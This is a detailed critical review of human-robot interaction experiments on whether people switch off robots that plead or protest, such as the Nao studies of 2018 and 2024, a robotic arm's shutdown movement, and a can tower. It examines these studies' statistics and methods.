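
### Reasons for leaving the robot on

Participants could explain in their own words why they had switched the robot off or left it on. The researchers sorted the answers of the 14 who left it on into six kinds of reason. One person could give several, so the numbers add up to 22:

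| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| Felt sorry for the robot | 8 |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| Thought they had a free choice | 3 |
| Wondered whether the interaction would go on | 2 |
| Were afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| Were surprised by the objection | 1 |

The two most common reasons closely follow the two things the robot had said, that it was scared and that it did not want to be switched off. A 21-year-old man wrote that fear is a strong emotion and that a good human being does not want to put anyone or anything through it. A 20-year-old woman wrote, "Because Nao said he does not want to be switched off". Business Insider quotes another participant who thought the Nao had asked "so sweetly and anxiously".

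Other reasons had little to do with pity. One woman was not sure how to operate the robot and did not want to do anything wrong, which is understandable because many people struggled with the button. Another was curious whether the Nao would keep interacting with her. A third person wrote, "I had the choice". The 13 out of 43 people who left the robot on include these three as well as those who felt sorry for it, so not all 13 acted out of pity.

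The paper also gives no reasons from the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off, although they answered the same questions. Without that comparison, eight sympathetic answers among the 14 people who left it on cannot show that sympathy made the difference. Many of the 30 who switched off a pleading robot may have felt just as sorry for it, in which case something other than pity would explain who left it on.

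On sliders from 1 to 101, participants rated the decision about switching the robot off as fairly easy (75 on average) and fairly clear (77). Their scruples averaged 39, with a standard deviation of 36.5, so some people had hardly any and others had a lot. These averages combine people who heard the plea with people who did not, and the half who did not hear it had little reason for scruples.

Sorting free answers into categories takes judgement, so two people independently coded a quarter of the material. Their agreement was .71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which the researchers regard as just about good enough. With 14 participants, moving one or two answers to another category would noticeably change the table, though pity would very likely still rank first.

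### A request or a free choice

The experimenter told participants over a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Taken literally, this gives permission, but people often phrase requests as offers, and an experimenter who says this may well be hoping that the participant will do it.

The researchers asked participants how they had understood the sentence, on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). The average was 2.92, near the middle, but many participants were sure that it was a request and many others were sure that it was a free choice. The standard deviation was 1.55, higher than the 1.41 that an even spread across all five points would give, so nearly half of the participants must have chosen 1 or 5.

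The ambiguity cannot explain the difference between 13 people and one, because everybody heard the same sentence, but it does affect how to interpret what the 13 people did. Anyone who heard a request and left the robot on sided with a robot against a human being. For someone who heard a free choice, leaving it on was a favour to the robot that took no effort and broke no rule, since the experimenter seemed not to mind either way and only the robot had expressed a preference. Őrsi and colleagues point out that the 2018 experimenter made no explicit request.

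Participants were free to leave the robot on, but Popular Science wrote that they "had to" turn it off and that 13 "refused to comply". This mistake makes the plea seem more powerful than it was. A reader could find it just as striking that 30 people heard the robot beg and still chose to switch it off.

However, when the robot did not object, 41 of 42 people took up the offer to switch it off, although they could have sat and waited for the experimenter. Horstmann and colleagues attribute this to habit, because the tasks were over and people are used to switching off a device when they have finished with it. Some may also have been following what they took to be a request. The rating does not help much to tell these explanations apart, because participants gave it afterwards, when those who had left the robot on had a reason to remember the offer as a free choice.

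### Cameras in the room

Although the cover story said nobody was watching, the room had two cameras, and the researchers accept that participants probably still knew someone would observe their behaviour.

Demand characteristics are features of an experiment that suggest to participants what the researcher expects and lead them to act accordingly. *Experimental studies of human–robot interaction* (2020), a review of such problems, warns that the field's common methods may make it hard to generalise from the laboratory to everyday settings. In the Nao study, the direction of any such effect is unclear, because people who felt observed might spare the robot to seem kind or switch it off to avoid seeming silly.

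Because of the cover story, some participants could have thought the robot's sudden plea came from the new algorithm they were supposedly testing, and played along to see where it led. Others might have thought the plea was one of the mistakes the cameras were supposedly there to catch. Both groups would wait longer before pressing the button, without having to believe that the robot was afraid.

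The researchers suggest repeating the experiment in people's homes or workplaces, comparing the Nao with an ordinary electronic device, and recruiting participants with less technical backgrounds. Such participants could well respond differently, since the plea delayed mainly people who were keen on technology and had few negative feelings about robots. The decision would also be different at home. In the laboratory, the Nao belonged to somebody else, the session was nearly over, and a participant who left it on could walk away a few minutes later without having to decide again.

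## The 2024 Nao study of a plea against an instruction

Őrsi and colleagues, at the University of Debrecen in Hungary, instructed every participant to switch the Nao off after the task, rather than offering them the choice as the 2018 study had. The robot then asked every participant not to switch it off. About a third left it on, a similar share to 2018, but this third includes people who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do, and nobody knows how many.

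The main question was whether people give in more readily to a robot that has worked with them as an equal than to one they have supervised.

### Crossing the board

Between October 2021 and October 2022, 114 students took part, one at a time. The researchers excluded eight of them, two because of their age and six because they had switched the Nao off before it could plead. That left 76 women and 30 men, with an average age of 21.

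The Nao stood on a table, switched off, while participants filled in questionnaires and learned the rules. The participants then switched it on, so they knew where the button was and had seen the robot start normally after being off. By contrast, the iCat's players had read that switching it off would erase its personality forever.

The task used a board of three by seven tiles with pictures of landscapes on them. The Nao had to get from one end to the other, moving one tile at a time and never diagonally. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three roles:

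- **Equal partner.** The participant and the robot each had a board to cross, and the participant moved a small figure. Each knew only the other's route. They took turns asking whether they could make a particular move, and whoever got a "no" missed a turn.
- **Supervisor.** Only the robot had a board to cross. It asked the participant's permission for every step.
- **Conversation only.** Nobody moved. The participant described a good route through the imaginary landscape, and the robot made three remarks along the way, ending with "Wow, that's great!"

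The equal partners had no real route. At fixed points, the robot refused four of their moves and asked for wrong moves itself, so that each side would be refused equally often.

At the end the Nao confirmed that the task was complete. When the participant was about to switch it off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

### Why an equal might be more persuasive

Őrsi and colleagues expected equal partners to comply with the plea more often than supervisors, partly because people have more influence over those who depend on them. Equal partners needed the Nao's permission to move, while supervisors needed nothing from it.

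The other reason came from *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021), in which a robot suggested different answers to people doing attention and memory tasks. The robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority. According to University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, the 32 volunteers worked with a humanoid robot called Pepper. For some of them, Pepper was the experimenter, while for others a human was the experimenter and Pepper was there to help with the tasks.

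This is weak support for the prediction, because Pepper was never anyone's subordinate. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may have resisted the authoritative robot because it threatened their autonomy. A robot that asks permission for every step hardly threatens anyone's autonomy, so by this reasoning the supervised Nao should have been at least as persuasive as the equal one, which had just blocked the participant four times. People may also accept a robot's answer to a memory question because they think it is probably right, which has little to do with whether they would grant it a favour.

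### No clear effect of the role

Of the 106 participants, 71 switched the robot off after the plea and 35 did not:

| Role | Switched off | Did not switch off | Share that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partner | 25 | 13 | 34% |
| Supervisor | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| Conversation only | 21 | 12 | 36% |

Differences this small could easily arise by chance ($\chi^2(2) = 0.50$, $p = .78$), so the results don't support the prediction. The role may still make a difference, since the gap between equal partners and supervisors is about 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −16 to 27. The researchers had planned for about 108 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting what statisticians call a medium-sized effect, which here would be something like 16%, 33% and 50% in the three groups. The study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

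Őrsi (2024) goes further in *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, a summary of the doctoral thesis based on this experiment, and concludes that a significant proportion of people will obey such a request "regardless of context". But the experiment covered a narrow range of contexts, since it used three versions of a board game with the same robot, room and kind of student.

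The relationship with the robot may also matter more when the human giving the instruction has less authority. In *He said, she said, it said*, Sembroski, Fraune and Šabanović (2017) had a robot and an experimenter give people conflicting orders. Participants defied the experimenter's instruction to turn the robot off when the experimenter had little authority and the robot belonged to their own group. Őrsi and colleagues did not vary the experimenter's authority, so their experiment could not have shown such a combined effect.

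### What counted as complying

After the plea, participants could switch the robot off, tell the experimenter that they did not want to, or say that they did not know what to do. Őrsi and colleagues group the last two responses as "didn't turn off" and do not report how many people gave each. The experimenter told those who did not know what to do that they could safely switch the Nao off without harming it. According to the article, everyone then switched it off.

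The 35 people delayed switching the robot off until they had spoken to the experimenter. This differs from 2018, when 14 people left the robot on and the session continued without anyone pressing the button.

According to the abstract, these participants "complied with the robot's request", and Oberlender and Erel also describe the study as measuring compliance. That word fits someone who told the experimenter, "I don't want to turn it off," but it is a much poorer fit for someone who asked what to do. A participant who asked had an instruction from a human and a conflicting request from a machine, and turned to the human to settle it, which is, if anything, deference to the experimenter. A careful person would also ask before switching off somebody else's expensive robot if it unexpectedly began to talk about being afraid, especially with the experimenter a few steps away.

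The article's discussion supports this reading, since it reports that these participants asked the experimenter for further directions instead of turning the robot off. But the thesis summary reports that they signalled they had finished the task and left the robot on, which would be a much clearer refusal. Without a breakdown of the 35, the number who meant to refuse could be anything from none to all of them.

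Separate categories would have solved the problem. In *I Know That Other Robot, You Can Turn Them Off* (Wright, Dang and Sebo, 2025), a "manager" robot told people to interfere with a clumsy "partner" robot, and finally to turn it off. Two researchers independently coded the videos and agreed in every case. They coded a response as compliance only if the person did exactly what the manager had asked, and used separate codes for partial compliance and for helping the partner robot instead. A similar scheme in Debrecen could have distinguished "refused", "asked for help" and "pressed the button", and a second person could have checked the coding.

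### Nine seconds and forty-five seconds

On average, 19.6 seconds passed between the end of the plea and the participant's decision, with a standard deviation of 23.4 seconds.

People who switched the robot off were faster than those who did not, and the difference was largest among supervisors. The article shows the averages for the separate groups only in a graph. The thesis summary gives two of them, 8.76 seconds for the fastest group and 45.2 for the slowest, but does not name the groups. The article's regression makes it possible to identify them. One column of its results carries the label β, but its numbers behave like $t$ values, which are differences divided by their standard errors. If the two averages belong to the 25 supervisors who switched the robot off and the 10 who did not, and the typical spread within groups is the 21.5 seconds that the regression implies, then

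$$t = \frac{45.2 - 8.76}{21.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{25}}} \approx 4.5$$

which matches the published value. The same arithmetic gives the other four averages:

| Role | Switched off (seconds) | Did not switch off (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal partner | about 15 | about 27 |
| Supervisor | 8.8 | 45.2 |
| Conversation only | about 18 | about 24 |

The six group averages, weighted by group size, combine to 19.6 seconds. This matches the published overall figure, so the group averages are very probably right.

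Őrsi and colleagues think supervisors were the least willing to accept that the robot could control them. The Nao had previously asked permission for everything, and its plea clashed with that behaviour, so supervisors found the plea easy to reject and hard to accept. The researchers consider this consistent with their original prediction.

There are reasons to doubt this result. The original prediction was about how many people would comply, and it failed. The researchers write that they added the combination of role and decision to their analysis because they noticed a pattern in the graph. A pattern spotted in the data will often come out as significant in the same data, so confirming it requires a new experiment.

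The role also made almost no difference to how long people took overall. Across both decisions, equal partners averaged about 19 seconds, supervisors 19 and people in the conversation-only role 20. The supervisors stand out only when they are divided by the decision they made, which was their own choice. If supervising a robot changed nobody's speed, but made slow deciders more likely to call the experimenter and quick deciders more likely to press the button, the supervisors who pressed would look faster and those who called the experimenter would look slower.

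The 45-second average comes from only ten people, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 19 to 71 seconds. The supervisors who switched the robot off had a standard deviation of only 6 seconds. Without the assumption of equal spread, the gap between the two groups of supervisors is still significant ($p \approx .01$), but it is no longer significantly larger than the gap among equal partners, however little the equal partners' times varied.

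The timing ended with a different action depending on what participants decided. They were already about to switch the robot off when it spoke, so those who went ahead only had to finish the movement. The others had to work out that they could talk to somebody behind a partition, and then do it. The experimenter did not prompt them, even when they hesitated for a long time. They may therefore have spent some of the extra seconds waiting for help, so their longer times don't necessarily show that accepting the plea was a harder decision.

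Even if the pattern is real, it may not be due to rank. Őrsi and colleagues point out that participants in the conversation-only group also talked more, speaking to the robot the whole time while supervisors only answered its questions.

### No silent robot, and an experimenter in the room

The researchers call the conversation-only group their control group, but it controls only for the working relationship. If the Nao had stayed silent, quite possibly almost nobody would have hesitated or asked a question, since participants had a clear instruction and were already carrying it out. But people sometimes leave a robot on for reasons other than a plea. In Wright and colleagues' experiment, the partner robot did not ask to stay on, yet only 15 of 50 people turned it off when the manager told them to. Nobody had told them that they had to follow the manager's instructions, so the situation was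 much looser than in Debrecen.

The exclusions may have slightly raised the share of people who did not switch the Nao off. Those who pressed the button before it could speak were presumably among the quickest to follow the instruction. If there were six of them and all would have ignored the plea, including them would lower the share from 33% to 31%.

The experimenter's presence is a bigger problem. In 2018, participants were alone and had to decide for themselves, whereas in Debrecen they could hand the decision to someone else. If the experimenter had been out of reach, some of the 35 might have pressed the button and others might have actually left the robot on. Participants may also have felt that the experimenter was listening.

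The same experimenter operated the robot and timed the decisions with a stopwatch app on a phone. A slow reaction would change a measurement by a fraction of a second, which hardly matters next to a gap of 36 seconds. It matters more that the experimenter knew each participant's role and had to judge on the spot when someone had started to press or had clearly said they were unsure. The researchers accept that video recordings would have been better.

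The Nao also spoke English, a foreign language for the participants. They had to understand an unexpected sentence about the dark, and perhaps wonder whether they had heard it correctly, while they were being timed. This could have lengthened everyone's times and prompted some of the questions to the experimenter. It is less likely to explain the differences between the roles, because the plea was the same for all of them.

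### Surprise, uncertainty and fear

After they had switched the robot off, participants answered a questionnaire and then had a short interview. The experimenter asked what the session had been like, how it felt to turn the robot on and off, and what their first thought was when they heard the plea. Three people independently looked through the experimenter's notes for expressions of emotion, and their agreement was strong (.87). One participant could express several emotions:

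| Emotion or experience | People (of 106) |
|---|---|
| Positive experience | 88 |
| Surprise | 51 |
| Novelty | 32 |
| Uncertainty | 27 |
| Fear | 26 |
| Enthusiasm or motivation | 20 |
| Naturalness | 20 |
| Unnaturalness | 16 |
| Negative experience | 12 |
| Tension | 12 |
| Belittling the robot | 10 |
| Feeling inexpert | 6 |
| Confidence | 4 |
| Distance or aversion | 3 |

The 88 positive answers probably reflect spending half an hour with a talking robot more than the plea. Surprise and uncertainty fit the idea that many people paused because they did not know what was going on. The article's example of fear comes from someone who found the robot's human form scary, so the fear in the table is not necessarily concern for the robot. One of the six people who felt inexpert had been afraid of ruining it.

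Pity does not appear in the table, although it was the most common reason for leaving the robot on in 2018. Őrsi and colleagues still write in their discussion that participants felt pity about turning the robot off. Some may have, and the raters may have put it under another heading, since the categories are broad. The article also does not break down the emotions by decision. If most of the 27 uncertain people were among the 35 who did not switch the robot off, many of those 35 were probably asking for help. If most of the uncertain people had pressed the button, a real wish to spare the robot would be more plausible among the 35. The researchers did use the questionnaire to relate people's decisions to their tension after the plea and their attitudes to robots, which gives a partial answer.

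## Attitudes and beliefs that go with leaving the robot on

The role people played in the 2024 board game did not explain who left the Nao on. Researchers have also looked at people's existing views, such as their general attitudes to robots and their beliefs about what a mind is. Őrsi and colleagues predicted that people with negative attitudes to robots would be less likely to do what the robot asked. They wrote that the 2018 Nao study and Spatola's 2019 study had already confirmed this, but the 2018 study, by Horstmann and colleagues, linked attitudes only to how long people took to press the button, not to whether they pressed it.

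### Measuring attitudes

Horstmann and colleagues used two questionnaires, both with answers from 1 to 5. The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale has 14 statements, such as "I would feel paranoid talking with a robot". The technical affinity scale has 19, such as "I enjoy trying an electronic device", and measures enthusiasm for technology in general.

Őrsi and colleagues wanted to measure more than dislike of robots, so they chose the Multi-dimensional Robot Attitude Scale. It has 49 statements in 12 groups, and people answer each one from −3 to +3. "I feel scared around robots" belongs to the group for negative attitudes, while other groups cover topics such as interest, usefulness and appearance.

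The 2024 scale was less reliable than the two from 2018. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely people's answers to a scale's statements go together, and values near 1 are best. Both 2018 scales reached .85, but the 2024 study's group of statements on negative attitudes reached only .51. Őrsi and colleagues had to drop part of that group to get above their minimum of .60, and they dropped four of the other groups altogether. A scale this noisy can easily hide a real connection between attitudes and behaviour.

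### Who waited longer in 2018

People with more negative attitudes pressed the button sooner, by about four seconds for each point on the scale. Each extra point of technical affinity went with about four seconds more. Horstmann and colleagues then tested whether the plea delayed some people more than others, using a regression in which the effect of the plea could change with the attitude score. Their estimates amount to

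$$\text{extra seconds after a plea} = 5.20 - 6.52 \times (\text{score} - \text{average score})$$

A simple slope is the effect that such an equation gives for one chosen score, and researchers usually calculate it at one standard deviation below the average and one above. The standard deviation here was 0.62, so the plea added about 9.2 seconds for someone with few negative attitudes and 1.2 seconds for someone with more. Only the 9.2-second delay differs significantly from zero.

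The same calculation for technical affinity, and for the style of the earlier conversation, gives these results:

| Source of the delay | Questionnaire | Extra seconds, low scorers | Extra seconds, high scorers | $p$ for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plea, compared with silence | Negative attitudes | 9.2 | 1.2 | .034 |
| Plea, compared with silence | Technical affinity | 2.1 | 8.6 | .077 |
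| Functional style, compared with social | Negative attitudes | 11.2 | −1.6 | .001 |
| Functional style, compared with social | Technical affinity | −3.2 | 8.7 | .002 |

In every row, the long delay is significant and the other figure is not. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that the robot's plea and style affected only people with few negative attitudes towards robots or a high affinity for technology. They suggest that negative assumptions make people unreceptive to what a robot does, and that technology enthusiasts were curious about what it would do next.

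The results do not establish that the plea delayed only people with a particular level of technical affinity. The delay was significant at one level and not at another, but this does not show that the two delays differ. The interaction term tests for that difference, and it was not significant ($p = .077$), although Horstmann and colleagues still count the result as support for their prediction.

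Horstmann and colleagues also use stronger labels than the scores justify. They write of people with "highly negative attitudes", but one standard deviation above the average is about 3.25 on a scale whose midpoint is 3, so these people were lukewarm about robots rather than hostile. Similarly, "low" technical affinity means a score of about 2.9. The study provides little evidence about people who detest robots or technology, because hardly any of them would have signed up.

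The four rows also all come from the same 69 people, so they are not four separate confirmations. The long waits occurred mostly among the 14 people who heard a functional robot plead. If a few of the slowest people in that group happened to like robots and gadgets, all four rows would show the pattern they do.

The groups were also imbalanced, with people who had the functional conversation scoring about 0.3 points higher on negative attitudes toward robots than people who had the social one. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty, though it may still be the explanation. Horstmann and colleagues do not state whether participants filled in this scale before or after meeting the robot. If it was after, the businesslike Nao may have made people more negative about robots. The scores would then be partly a result of the experiment and could not be used to measure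 the attitudes people had beforehand.

Evidence from other kinds of experiment is mixed. In two online experiments by Grundke and colleagues (2024), 391 and 617 people read about a robot that either had or lacked complex, human-like abilities. Negative attitudes to robots increased people's aversion to the robot with the complex mind relative to the simpler one. This fits the idea that people who dislike robots are unmoved, or even annoyed, when one shows signs of an inner life. But *Understanding the Uncanny* reports 48 correlations between the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and people's aversion to various robots, including how often they chose to end an encounter. None was significant, although chance alone would typically produce two or three significant results.

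### Beliefs about mind and body

In 2019, Spatola studied a more basic belief, whether the mind is separate from the body. Dualists hold that it is, while on the computational view the mind results from processes that a machine could in principle also carry out. According to Őrsi and colleagues, a human asked Spatola's participants to turn the robot off while the robot protested, much as in Debrecen. Those who believed in a separate mind were more likely to have negative attitudes to robots and to turn the robot off.

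The connection makes sense, because people who think no hardware could have a mind can dismiss a robot's talk of fear as mere sound. Those with a computational view of the mind can't dismiss it on principle, but they can believe that a machine could one day have a mind and still be sure that the robot in front of them doesn't.

Thellman and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual yes-or-no questions about robot minds often don't make clear whether they are about today's robots or robots in principle, and that they don't let people answer that they are undecided. They add that little is known about how beliefs about robot minds affect what people do with a robot.

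The size of the belief's effect is also unclear. Őrsi and colleagues note that Spatola reports relationships between variables but no raw frequencies for what people did. "More likely" could therefore mean a gap of five percentage points or fifty, and readers cannot compare the share of dualists who left the robot on with the 30% reported in 2018 or the 33% in 2024.

Spatola also measured people's beliefs rather than assigning them. Dualists may differ from other people in religion, education or experience with computers, and any of these could affect how they treat a robot. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Participants read a message in which an expert argued either that the mind has non-material aspects no machine can copy or that it consists of physical processes a machine can copy. They then saw a picture of a humanoid robot called Erica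 and rated how comfortable they would be in a shop or restaurant that employed such a robot. A switch-off experiment could open with the same two messages, so that any difference in behaviour would be due to the argument people had read.

Two positions may be too few. Őrsi and colleagues mention that Spatola merged different religious standpoints into the dualist and computational ones to keep the study manageable. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) later measured animism, the belief that spirits exist in all material things, in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*. In their first experiment, 270 participants from 27 countries looked at scenes with a humanoid robot and judged descriptions such as "iCub is scanning the environment" and "iCub is interested in these objects". Animist beliefs were associated with a greater tendency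 to see the robot as having a mind or spirit, or as close to human, and through these tendencies with crediting robots with thoughts, emotions and intentions. An animist may well believe that spirits are distinct from bodies, and so count as a dualist, but still be willing to credit a Nao with a spirit and might be the most reluctant to switch it off. This is a guess, because the experiment did not ask anyone to switch off a robot.

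### Attitudes and unease in 2024

In Debrecen, participants filled in the attitude scale before they switched the Nao on, so the robot could not have influenced their answers. The planned test showed no significant difference in negative attitudes between the 71 people who switched it off and the 35 who did not ($U = 1114$, $p = .388$). If every person who switched the robot off is paired with every person who did not, members of one group had the more negative attitude in about 55% of the pairs, where 50% would mean no connection.

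Őrsi and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how several variables together change the odds of a decision. Their first model included gender, age, the participant's role, the usable attitude scores and three scores from the questionnaire after the session. It did not predict the decision significantly ($\chi^2(21) = 22.4$, $p = .378$). This is unsurprising because the model had 21 terms and only 35 people had not switched the robot off. That is fewer than two people per term, while a common rule of thumb is to have about ten in the smaller group for each term.

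They next tried variants of the model and kept the one that fitted best, which has three variables ($\chi^2(3) = 13.7$, $p = .003$):

| One point more of | Odds ratio for switching off | 95% interval | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension after the plea | 0.69 | 0.51 to 0.93 | .014 |
| Comfort with the Nao | 1.43 | 1.03 to 2.00 | .032 |
| Negative attitudes to robots | 1.67 | 1.04 to 2.67 | .033 |

Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. Across the whole sample, 71 people switched the robot off and 35 did not, so the odds of switching off were about 2 to 1. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change when a score rises by one point. From the average chance of switching off, 67%, one more point of tension lowers the chance to about 58%, and one more point of negative attitudes raises it to about 77%.

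The $p$ value of .003 is too low because it is calculated as if the researchers had picked the three variables in advance. If none of the 21 terms were related to the decision or to each other, the three that fit best would still reach a $\chi^2$ of almost 11 on average, which corresponds to $p \approx .01$ in the standard test. The actual $\chi^2$ of 13.7 is not far above that. The three associations are therefore hypotheses to test in a new experiment. Their odds ratios are probably too far from 1, since a search for the best fit favours variables whose effects chance has exaggerated.

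The result for tension has a further problem. The score combines four statements, and the two with the most weight are "I was very unsure whether I should turn NAO off" and one about how hard it was to choose between the robot and the experimenter. But the 35 people who "didn't turn off" the robot include those who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do, and their later agreement that they had been unsure adds almost no information. The two statements about surprise and fright would have been more informative, but they contribute much less to the score.

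Comfort mostly means not having found the Nao frightening or unnatural. People who felt uncomfortable with it were more likely to leave it on, the opposite of what one would expect if people spared the robot because they had grown fond of it. Őrsi and colleagues speculate that uneasy participants may have been too shocked to act, or may have obeyed a robot that seemed afraid, but they accept that they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their experiment. Participants also gave these ratings after the decision, and someone who had just had to ask for help behind a partition had good reason to call the session unnatural.

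Negative attitudes are related to the decision in the regression but not in the direct comparison, and both results could be right. The published statistics imply a correlation of about .4 between negative attitudes and comfort, presumably because people who are wary of robots feel less at ease with one. If wariness makes people press the button while unease stops them, the two effects would largely cancel out in a simple comparison, and only a model that includes both would reveal them. But if the decision itself influenced the comfort ratings, adding them to the model could create a spurious link between negative attitudes and the decision.

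### The claim about positive attitudes

Őrsi and colleagues conclude that positive attitudes to robots make people more likely to leave the robot on, and they warn that attitudes can be too positive. Their final model includes a score for negative attitudes but no measure of positive ones. A low negative score doesn't necessarily mean a positive attitude, since a person who isn't scared of robots may find them boring. The first model included positive measures, such as interest in robots and familiarity ("I would feel relaxed with a robot in my home"), and a nine-statement score for how much people had liked working with the Nao, but none of these were kept in the final model.

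The earlier studies they cite give the claim little extra support. In the iCat experiment, Bartneck and colleagues varied how agreeable the robot was, not how people felt about robots, and everyone switched it off. Their abstract recommends "an agreeable attitude", but for the robot. The 2018 results concern how quickly people pressed the button, among those who did. Spatola's study deals with the decision itself, but without frequencies, readers cannot tell whether the effect is large enough to matter.

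General attitudes toward robots have so far been little help in predicting whether someone will switch off one that pleads. The only planned test with published numbers found almost no effect, but the 2024 scale was so noisy that a modest effect is still quite possible.

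## Comparison experiments on silent shutdown and other protests

In the 2018 study by Horstmann and colleagues, nearly everyone switched off the Nao when it kept silent. A few other experiments separate the plea from the switching off. In one, people turn off a robot that never objects. In others, a robot objects to something else, such as knocking down a tower it has built or going into a closet.

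### A robotic arm that goes limp

Oberlender and Erel worked with 40 undergraduates at Reichman University in Israel, half of them women. They chose an industrial robotic arm because it has no human features. Each participant spent about two minutes sorting long and short screws into a box while the arm appeared to take an interest. It nodded in greeting, scanned the screws from side to side and bobbed up and down between the screws and the participant. A hidden operator controlled these movements, but the researcher told participants that the arm was learning to sort.

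The researcher then asked the participant to turn the arm off with a power switch to "prevent overheating". For half of the participants, the switch cut all the motors at once, which is how robots normally shut down, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm slowly folded into itself before the motors cut out. An animator had helped design this movement to look like falling asleep. The researchers assigned people at random while keeping the two groups balanced on gender and negative attitudes to robots.

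When the researchers asked participants to describe their experience, 17 of the 20 who had seen the arm collapse used words such as "dead", "dying" and "lifeless". The other three used more neutral descriptions, such as going to sleep. Among those who had seen it fold up, 17 gave neutral descriptions and three gave negative ones ($\chi^2(1) = 19.6$, $p < .001$).

In each group, 14 people also talked about how the shutdown had affected them. Eleven of the 14 who saw the collapse reacted negatively. One woman called it tragic, and another thought the arm looked helpless. Ten of the 14 who saw the arm fold up reacted positively, often calling it cool, and one man said it had calmed him down. Eighteen of the 20 people in the collapse group wanted a different shutdown movement, compared with four of the 20 in the folding group. The collapse group's suggestions resembled the folding movement, which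 they had not seen.

Oberlender and Erel go too far in concluding that all 40 participants treated the movement as human-like. Their examples include participants who thought the arm had gently returned to its place or had broken down for a moment, and people talk about lifts and printers in much the same way. But the difference between the groups is far too large to depend on a few doubtful cases.

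Participants also rated the arm on the Godspeed questionnaire, which normally uses five-point scales:

| Rating | Arm collapsed | Arm folded up | Two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 3.49 | 3.84 | .055 |
| Animacy | 2.68 | 3.09 | .019 |
| Intelligence | 3.05 | 3.61 | .015 |

The $p$ values here follow from the published $t$ values. Oberlender and Erel give the last two as below .01, which is correct only for a one-sided test.

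People spoke of death mostly when describing the arm they rated as less alive. They gave the ratings after the shutdown, and the animacy scale includes a choice between "dead" and "alive", so someone who had just watched an arm "die" may well have ticked a box near "dead". The scores probably reflect the last few seconds of the session more than the two minutes before it.

The experiment shows that switching off a robot can upset people even when it doesn't plead. But both switches turned the arm off, and most people who saw it fold up were not upset, so the collapse bothered people rather than the switching off itself. They also saw the collapse only after pressing the switch, so it could not have discouraged them from pressing it. Oberlender and Erel report no refusals or hesitation times, and their request gave people a reason to think that switching the arm off was good for it. People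 who had seen the collapse once might hesitate the next time, but testing that would take a second session.

### A tower the robot had built

A robot's protest can change what people do even when nobody is about to switch it off. In *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (2012), Briggs and Scheutz had students at Tufts University in the United States give spoken orders to a Nao robot in a room with three towers of aluminium cans. While the student watched, the Nao put the last can on the red tower, raised its arms in triumph and said it was very proud of the tower. The students were told to have the robot knock down at least one tower, and that more would be better.

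In the first experiment, the Nao obeyed ten of the 20 students without complaint. With the other ten, it resisted any order to knock down the red tower. After the first order it pointed out that it had just built the tower, and after the second that it had worked really hard on it. After the third it said "Please, no!", knelt down with its head in its hand and made sobbing noises. It did not walk to the tower until a fourth order, and then it went slowly, with its head down.

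A second experiment in the same paper had 13 students, all with the protesting robot. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object* (2015), later compared a spoken protest with a written one, which appeared on a laptop screen after a beep, with a sad-face emoticon in place of the sobbing. These are the results for all the groups:

| Experiment | Robot's response | Students | Left the red tower standing |
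|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, first | Obeyed | 10 | 0 |
| 2012, first | Spoken protest | 10 | 4 |
| 2012, second | Spoken protest | 13 | 8 |
| 2015 | Spoken protest | 21 | 8 |
| 2015 | Written protest | 21 | 11 |

One of the eight in the second experiment never tried to knock down the red tower and so never heard the protest.

Only the first experiment included a robot that did not protest, and it was very small. Four of the ten students who heard a protest left the tower standing, compared with none of the ten who heard no protest. Briggs and Scheutz used a one-sided test, which gives $p = .043$ (they print .4334, evidently a misplaced decimal point). A two-sided test gives about .09. The later groups make the effect more convincing, since 19 of the 43 students who heard a spoken protest left the tower standing, and comparing them with the ten who heard none gives $p \approx .01$. But the students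 in the later experiments were not randomly assigned alongside those ten, so this comparison is less reliable than one within a single randomized experiment would be, even with the same $p$ value.

The protest also affected students who did not give in. In the first experiment, eight of the ten sent the robot to another tower after it objected, although some later came back to the red one. The other two had left the red tower until last and had nowhere else to send the robot. One student tried to bargain by ordering the robot to knock the tower down and then rebuild it. Students rated their comfort with giving the order on a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 9 (very comfortable), averaging 5.0 if the robot protested and 8.5 if it did not. However, comfort did not differ significantly between students who gave in and those who insisted.

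In the second experiment, however, students who had the tower knocked down were more confident that the robot was remote-controlled than those who spared it, at 7.6 out of 9 against 4.4. The experimenter was in fact operating it from outside the room. But the students answered after making their decision, and some may have believed this partly because it is more comfortable to have overruled a remote-controlled toy than a robot with something to lose.

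The protest also worked in writing. Eleven of 21 people gave in to the written protest and eight of 21 to the spoken one. That difference could easily be chance ($p = .54$), and a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible. Briggs and colleagues nevertheless suggest that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, although fewer people gave in to the spoken protest. They also assigned students to spoken or written protest by the day they came in, which is weaker than assigning each person at random.

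These figures do not show how often people would give in to a robot's plea not to be switched off. The Nao had to carry out the order itself, and it refused three times. The briefing sheet listed four commands but did not tell students what to do if the robot refused, so a student who gave up after "Please, no!" may simply have concluded that it would not obey. In the written group, ten of the eleven students who spared the tower gave the robot's reluctance as their reason. A person switching off a Nao can press the button even if it begs to stay on. Students could also spare the red tower and still complete the task by having either of the others knocked down.

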